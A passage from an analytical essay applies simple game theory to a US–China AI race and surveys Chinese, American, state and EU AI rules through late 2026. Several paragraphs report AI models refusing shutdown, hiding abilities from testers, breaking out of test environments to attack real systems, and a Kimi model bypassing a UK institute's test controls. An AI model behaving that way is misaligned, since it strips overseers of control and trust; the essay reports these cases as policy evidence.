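At *p* = 0.5, a country should hold back only if *q* is below about 45%, so a country that thinks its rival is 50% likely to race should race too. At *p* = 0.9, it should hold back unless it is at least 93% sure that the rival will race.

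Tegmark's estimate of the chance of losing control is over 90%, whereas Ball's offhand figure for a murderous AI takeover was around 0.01%. The 5–25% that Noosphere89 attributed to Amodei lies between them. The three figures measure slightly different things, and none is exactly *p*, but they are so far apart that this matters little. With these payoffs, a country that accepts either of the lower estimates is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that accepts Tegmark's is in an assurance game and needs very little assurance that its rival will hold back. But even at Tegmark's estimate, a country that was certain its rival would race would do slightly better by racing too (0.09) than by holding back (0.03). Self-interest alone is enough to make a country hold back, whatever its rival does, only when disaster is nearly certain. The lower the estimate, the surer a country needs to be that its rival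 will hold back, and below 1/3 it also needs some way to make cheating unprofitable.

Tegmark could reasonably object to the payoffs, since he thinks AGI would add little to what tool AI can provide. If being first were worth 1.05 instead of 1.5, racing against a country that held back would stop being the better choice once *p* reached about 5%. If it were worth 3, *p* would have to reach 67%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether he is right about tool AI.

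The example also assumes that *p* is the same however many countries race, whereas Tegmark expects competitors to cut corners. Suppose a lone racer has a 50% chance of losing control but two racers have a 90% chance. A country whose rival is certain to race can expect 0.15 if it holds back and only 0.09 if it races too. It should then hold back whatever the rival does, as Tegmark says. This result requires a second racer to cut the chance of keeping control by more than two-thirds. That is possible, but it makes competition the main danger, while Tegmark's argument begins with the claim that nobody knows how to control AGI.

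The same numbers show why Wagman can accept imperfect verification. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and both countries have agreed to hold back. A country that cheats gets 1.20 if the other side never notices, but 0.72 if the other side notices early enough to join the race on equal terms. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of detection is below about 42%. At Ball's estimate, it would be the better choice if the chance of detection were below about 83%, so the less dangerous a government thinks AGI is, the better the inspections have to be. In practice the other side might also notice too late to catch up, which would make cheating more attractive.

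### Reducing risk on parallel tracks

A country acting alone has options short of holding back completely. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed one in July 2026 that he calls "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects both countries to keep developing AI, but proposes that each also reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other does. Like Tegmark, he thinks the most important decisions will be domestic and self-interested.

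The worked example supports Tegmark's case. Suppose both countries are racing at *p* = 0.5, so that each has an expected payoff of 0.45. One of them then adopts precautions that cut its own risk of losing control to 40% but slow it down. It is still better off as long as its chance of finishing first stays above 40%, even if its rival takes no precautions. A country can therefore have good reason to regulate its AI companies even when it has no good reason to stop them.

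Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that the main American safety bills of the time would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1%. This would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold, whereas selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. These figures are useful evidence against the claim that any safety rule would make America lose the race with China. They do not measure the effect of Tegmark's standards, which would forbid AGI until somebody could guarantee control of it.

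Sheehan also wants the two governments to talk, as a complement to what each does at home. They could share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Some of these methods would also help the other side build better AI, so he would look for ones that made a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Talking would also give each side some idea of how well the other understood the risks. Without that, he thinks, both will assume the worst and race harder. Knowing that the other side understands a risk is only weak assurance, since its officials may still decide to take it.

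He would not let China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that regards safety as a concession will do it badly. He sees binding agreements as a bonus. He admits that his approach may prove insufficient, and the example suggests one reason why. If safety research lowered *p* from 0.5 to 0.3, two countries already racing would each get 0.63 instead of 0.45. But racing alone would then be worth 1.05, slightly more than holding back together, so the research would also remove their reason to stop.

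## What China and the United States have done so far

Tegmark predicted that China and the United States would each restrain their own companies out of self-interest, and that their rules would then converge. A rule is good evidence for the first prediction only if companies have to obey it and it deals with loss of control, because governments would have reasons to regulate deepfakes, political content and hacking tools even if AI were perfectly controllable.

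| Measure | Date | Binding? | Aimed at loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Yes | No |
| China: rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Yes | No |
| China: rules on generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | No |
| China: guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | No | Partly |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Partly |
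| US: export order against two Anthropic models | June 2026, lifted after 18 days | Yes | No |
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Partly |
| New York: RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Yes | Partly |
| EU: AI Act rules for the most capable models | August 2025 | Yes | Partly |

Neither the Chinese government nor the US federal government has adopted a binding measure aimed even partly at loss of control over AI, though two American states and the European Union have.

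### Musk's warning and China's first AI rules

Tegmark's evidence that the Chinese government acts out of self-interest includes a story he heard from Elon Musk. In a CNBC interview that Newsio reproduces, he said Musk met senior Chinese officials in early 2023 and told them that if somebody built AGI, a superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would control China. Tegmark said that some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that" and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

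Musk may have influenced one set of China's AI rules, but he did not start Chinese AI regulation. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about a year before the meeting. They required companies to register influential algorithms with the state and let users turn off personalised feeds. Regulators issued the rules on synthetic media in November 2022, and these took effect in January 2023. Tegmark was probably thinking of the rules on generative AI, which regulators published in draft on 11 April 2023 and in final form that July. A meeting in March could have come just before the draft, but Musk's well-known visit to Beijing that year began on 30 May, seven weeks after it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the most restrictive period of Chinese AI policy from 2020 to late 2022, when the Party was reasserting control over technology companies.

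The generative AI rules also focus mainly on content rather than loss of control. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its security and register its algorithm, and the chatbot must uphold "core socialist values". This is a binding check before release, much like the one Tegmark wants. The final version also explicitly exempted developers who did not offer their systems to the public in China. If Musk had frightened officials about AGI, they probably would not have added that exemption, since an uncontrollable system is dangerous in the laboratory too.

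The 2023 rules restrict domestic use while leaving development largely alone, which is roughly how Kendra Schaefer expected Beijing to treat AGI.

### What China did in 2026

Chinese officials have since written a good deal about loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Xi Jinping told officials in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control". In July he said it should always remain under human control.

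The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, came out on 14 September 2026. A national standards committee called TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that its progress might outrun people's ability to predict and control it. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. The last example closely resembles the OpenAI incident. The framework calls for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

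The same committee calls innovation the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese company could read the committee's document as a warning about runaway AI or as a reason to build more AI in China.

The framework is not law. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators could still measure companies against it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that testing would combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. An official from the internet regulator's technical centre admitted that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing.

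This guidance probably influences companies more in China than a voluntary pledge does in America, because a Chinese company needs the same regulators' goodwill to launch its next product. But it does not require anyone to show that a system is controllable before building it. The guidelines on AI agents that the regulator and other agencies issued in May are more practical. Under them, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

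On the day TC260 published its framework, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about the American laboratory heads' call for a slowdown. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Xinhua headlined its report *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, noted that the answer was shorter than the ministry's answers on other subjects.

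The reply and the framework can be reconciled, because Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up America's lead, and officials in Beijing could believe in the danger while suspecting his motives. Still, a government that expected an American laboratory to lose control of its AI should have been glad to hear that the laboratory wanted to slow down. The day before, China's state security minister had expressed a more conventional fear, writing that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. That fear gives China a reason to build its own advanced AI.

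The evidence for Tegmark's prediction improved in November. On 3 November, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could include development, a stage the 2023 rules mostly left out. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The law is still only a plan, but if it requires developers to prove they can control their systems, it will be the first clear success for Tegmark's prediction.

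Chinese companies have also begun to publish more about safety, though no law requires it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them came with a safety report. Tencent then released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

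Other companies mostly tried to prevent misuse. Moonshot made its latest Kimi model worse at hacking, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages, and Alibaba added guardrails to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Moonshot had particular reason to be careful because an earlier Kimi model had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's test controls in August.

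Thorbecke thinks self-interest on both sides is more likely to bring progress than a grand agreement, because the Party has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its hold on power. That is very close to Tegmark's view. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, is less sure that countries can manage separately. He said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to make every country safe.

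### What the United States did

The United States has no binding federal safety standard that an AI model must meet before release. Amodei was still asking Congress for mandatory testing in November 2026.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to it and to the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). The company pulled the models but disputed the government's reasons.

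The order rested on the Commerce Department's power to control exports. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain how the order applied to Anthropic's staff. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, examined these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

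An official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The dispute was about whether users could bypass the model's safeguards, and had little to do with whether the model might escape its maker's control. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

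In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the order because it proved that the government could pause AI if it wanted to, although he thought officials had handled it like "a clown show". Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts he was talking to, worried that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, and said that Dean Ball had made similar comments. Both points are fair. The order shows that Washington can act quickly against an AI company. But it is poor evidence for Tegmark's prediction, because an export order controls who may use a model, and Anthropic could have gone on developing something far more dangerous with American staff.

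The states have done more about loss of control. California's SB 53, which Ball supported, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model causing great harm by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law doesn't require a regulator to approve models, so a company could comply while openly accepting a risk that Tegmark would consider far too high.

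New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. New York therefore came close to adopting a safety standard in Tegmark's sense but enacted a disclosure law instead.

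The federal government has tried to limit such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump described fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but Bloomberg also quoted him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

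This is a real change of tone, and Tegmark had predicted that American security officials would start to take superintelligence seriously, but it has not produced a standard. Tegmark could answer that a president who talks of a hoax clearly does not understand the danger yet. His prediction would then depend on a change of mind, and he cannot say when that will happen. This answer is less convincing for China, where official documents already describe the danger in some detail but the binding rules still deal with other things.

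### Whether the rules are converging

Tegmark expected the two governments to adopt standards first and talk afterwards, but they have started talking without the standards. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

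Xi then visited Washington for three days in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the phrase does not limit the talks to systems beyond human ability.) They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". It could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. But the White House did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working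 groups might keep disputes from escalating.

The two leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. He told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

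AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that a human should be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Xi and Joe Biden had reached a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Thorbecke called the new understanding "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". It has no visible means of verification, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Even if both armies honoured it, a company in either country could still lose control of a new model.

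The two countries continued to compete. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

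The two countries also have not begun to press others to join them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the APEC meeting. China has been recruiting partners without the United States, and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). TC260 wants countries to align their rules and technical standards, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, as one place for this. These efforts might eventually produce common standards for a Chinese-led group, but not for both China and the United States.

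The EU is a better test of whether other countries follow the first to regulate. Its AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among those risks, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

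The EU has influenced several American companies but has not persuaded the American government. South Korea followed with its own broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026 but gave companies at least a year's grace before any fines. The EU has since delayed its rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to wait until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay did not cover the rules on general-purpose models. European politicians were worried at the time about falling behind America and China. Under Tegmark's argument, they had little reason to worry about this.

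Countries took decades to harmonise their rules for medicines, so two years without doing the same for AI is not much of a failure. The clearest example of harmonisation so far is within the United States, where Hochul's amendments brought New York's AI law close to California's, partly to give companies a single set of requirements. Tegmark expects national regulators to align their rules for the same reason, but New York and California did not have to worry about losing an arms race to each other.
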